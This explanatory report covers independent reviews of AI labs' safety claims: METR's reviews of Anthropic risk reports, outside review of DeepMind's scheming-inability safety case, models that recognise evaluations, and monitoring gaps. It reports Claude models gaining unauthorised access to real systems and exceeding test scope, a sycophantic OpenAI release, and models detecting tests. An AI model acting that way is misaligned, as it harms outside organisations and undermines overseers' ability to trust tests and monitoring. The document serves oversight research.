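Human oversight failed before release, when people had some of the right evidence but discounted it. It worked afterwards because anyone using ChatGPT could see the problem and OpenAI could still withdraw the model. OpenAI then began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised that problems such as deception could block a release even when user trials looked good. It also planned an optional early trial for volunteers and said it would refine its training to steer models away from flattery. Several of these changes are promises to weigh evidence differently, which outsiders can judge only by later releases.

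### A low-risk verdict that rests on limited abilities

Users cannot complain about a goal that is hidden from them, so checking a model for hidden goals requires a different kind of review. One example is the reviews by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models and their developers' safety claims.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) presents a chain of eight claims about the risk from misaligned models, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that a model is very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects it everywhere. Anthropic bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, as well as on how it trained the current models and how they behaved in tests. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic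 considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. But they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

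That last doubt greatly weakens the reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the risk is high. Suppose also that an assessment always concludes "low" when the risk is low, but still concludes "low" nine times out of ten when the risk is high. A conclusion of "low" then reduces the chance of high risk only from 20% to about 18%.

A verdict of low risk that rests on a model's limited abilities also goes out of date as models become more capable. If a hypothetical model has a 10% chance of having a dangerous goal and a 1% chance of being able to carry it out, the risk is 0.1%. If the next model has the same chance of having a dangerous goal but a 30% chance of being able to carry it out, the risk is 3%, even though nobody has learned more about either model's goals.

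Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not search the underlying records for incidents that the monitoring had missed, so they could not establish how many there were.

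Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers clarified some wording and improved one part of their method in response to Anthropic's comments, but they changed none of their conclusions.

Reviewers can find errors in a document without access to the systems it describes. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of another part of an earlier risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no", and it objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse to show much about overall risk. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because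 of other evidence that had appeared since, including METR's own tests of the model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

### More access for reviewers, fewer details for readers

METR's access has since grown. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that, a year later, Anthropic let METR's researchers use internal systems much as its own employees do. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review under the older terms and did not have this access.

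METR published its first results under the new arrangement in November 2026. They cover how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which is a question about abilities rather than goals. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Early warnings exist to give people time to act before the risk becomes high, so a disagreement about one matters even when both sides agree that the current risk is low.

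The public can check less of this work than it could of the earlier reviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on much of the rest.

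Access did not settle every question. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

### Whether ordinary oversight stops severe harm

Google DeepMind has also relied on limited abilities to argue that a model is safe. In 2025, Phuong and colleagues published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, in two steps:

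- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled people.
- Tests indicate that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both steps hold, the model is safe in this respect whatever its goals are.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers, who each spent about one day a week for three months examining the argument. They praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and making its tests public. They mainly challenged a premise behind the first step, that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind describes its support for the premise as "threat modelling and examples",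 but the reviewers found only a short paragraph arguing that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging their company.

The reviewers offer two counterexamples that involved no stealth. In each, someone made one bad change to an important system, and the usual controls failed to stop it. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes.

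The second example is weaker than the first, because the reviewers set the threshold for severe financial harm at $1 billion. Both were accidents, while the safety case is about a model that pursues its own objectives. A saboteur seeking a particular outcome would have needed more than luck. Still, the premise is hard to defend as written, because people under ordinary oversight did cause enormous damage. A deliberate flaw that looked like an honest mistake might have passed the same controls. The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were also providing ordinary oversight.

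The safety case doesn't define "severe", so readers cannot tell which incidents would refute the premise. DeepMind could reply that neither incident was severe. Elsewhere, it has described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and a day of crashed computers may not qualify. DeepMind took little part in the review. It clarified the intent of its main claim before the work started and could comment on a draft near the end.

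The reviewers also could not tell who would be overseeing the model. The safety case covers "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. A bad change would face different checks in each. They add that DeepMind will be working to increase situational awareness because it makes an AI product more useful, even though the safety case relies partly on the model lacking it. They therefore want an argument of this kind to state what observations would invalidate it. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

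### Models that suspect a test

Arguments about what a model can or would do depend heavily on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. AISI reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests conduct rather than skill.

Using a test to predict ordinary use assumes that the model would behave the same way if it did not suspect a test. Suppose 1,000 test runs contain no bad behaviour. If the runs are representative, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad behaviour is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of them, and such suspicion always makes it behave well, only the other 40 are informative, and the upper limit rises to about 7% at the same confidence level.

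This calculation assumes the worst case. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is, and may behave equally well either way. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an earlier example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests. That made it harder for researchers to tell whether the model was aligned or performing for an evaluator. Anthropic's researchers concluded that there was nothing malicious in it.

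Interpreting the 96% also requires knowing how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it does so just as often, the suspicion gives no reason to expect different behaviour there. If it rarely does, the tests mostly show how it behaves when it thinks someone may be evaluating it, and the underdetermination argument applies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

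Suspecting a test can also make a model's behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A model that believes its actions have no real consequences may do things in a test that it would not do elsewhere, so tests can overstate a danger as well as understate it.

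AISI, an outside tester, saw similar behaviour in the summer of 2026 when it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5 had also found that it sometimes acts recklessly or destructively in pursuit of a user's goals. AISI's test added another setting in which this happened. AISI has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

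If people can learn less from tests about how models behave in ordinary use, they have to rely more on monitoring that use. Monitoring is also getting harder, in some respects faster than AISI had expected, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings.

### How long a failure can go unseen

One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January 2026, but the company did not find it until August. It had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have reached the internet, and on 30 July it disclosed the three incidents it had found. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found these transcripts while gathering material to share with METR, the outside reviewer,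 so the review contributed to the discovery before METR had read anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. This is good evidence about failures that involve internet access, but it is little evidence about those that leave no sign of it, such as a subtle flaw in a piece of code. The reviewer was a Claude model, so it may also have shared blind spots with the models it was checking.

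These reports show that certain failures can happen and roughly how long people took to notice and correct them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering model after about five days because millions of people could see what was wrong, but the January intrusion went unnoticed in a log for about seven months.

We can't tell from case reports how often failures go unseen, because a report exists only if somebody noticed something. Four known failures of a certain kind mean there were about four in total if reviewers find nearly all of them, but probably around forty if they find one in ten, and the published reports could look the same either way. Estimating the share that reviewers find requires cases where someone already knows the answer, such as the planted goals in auditing games.
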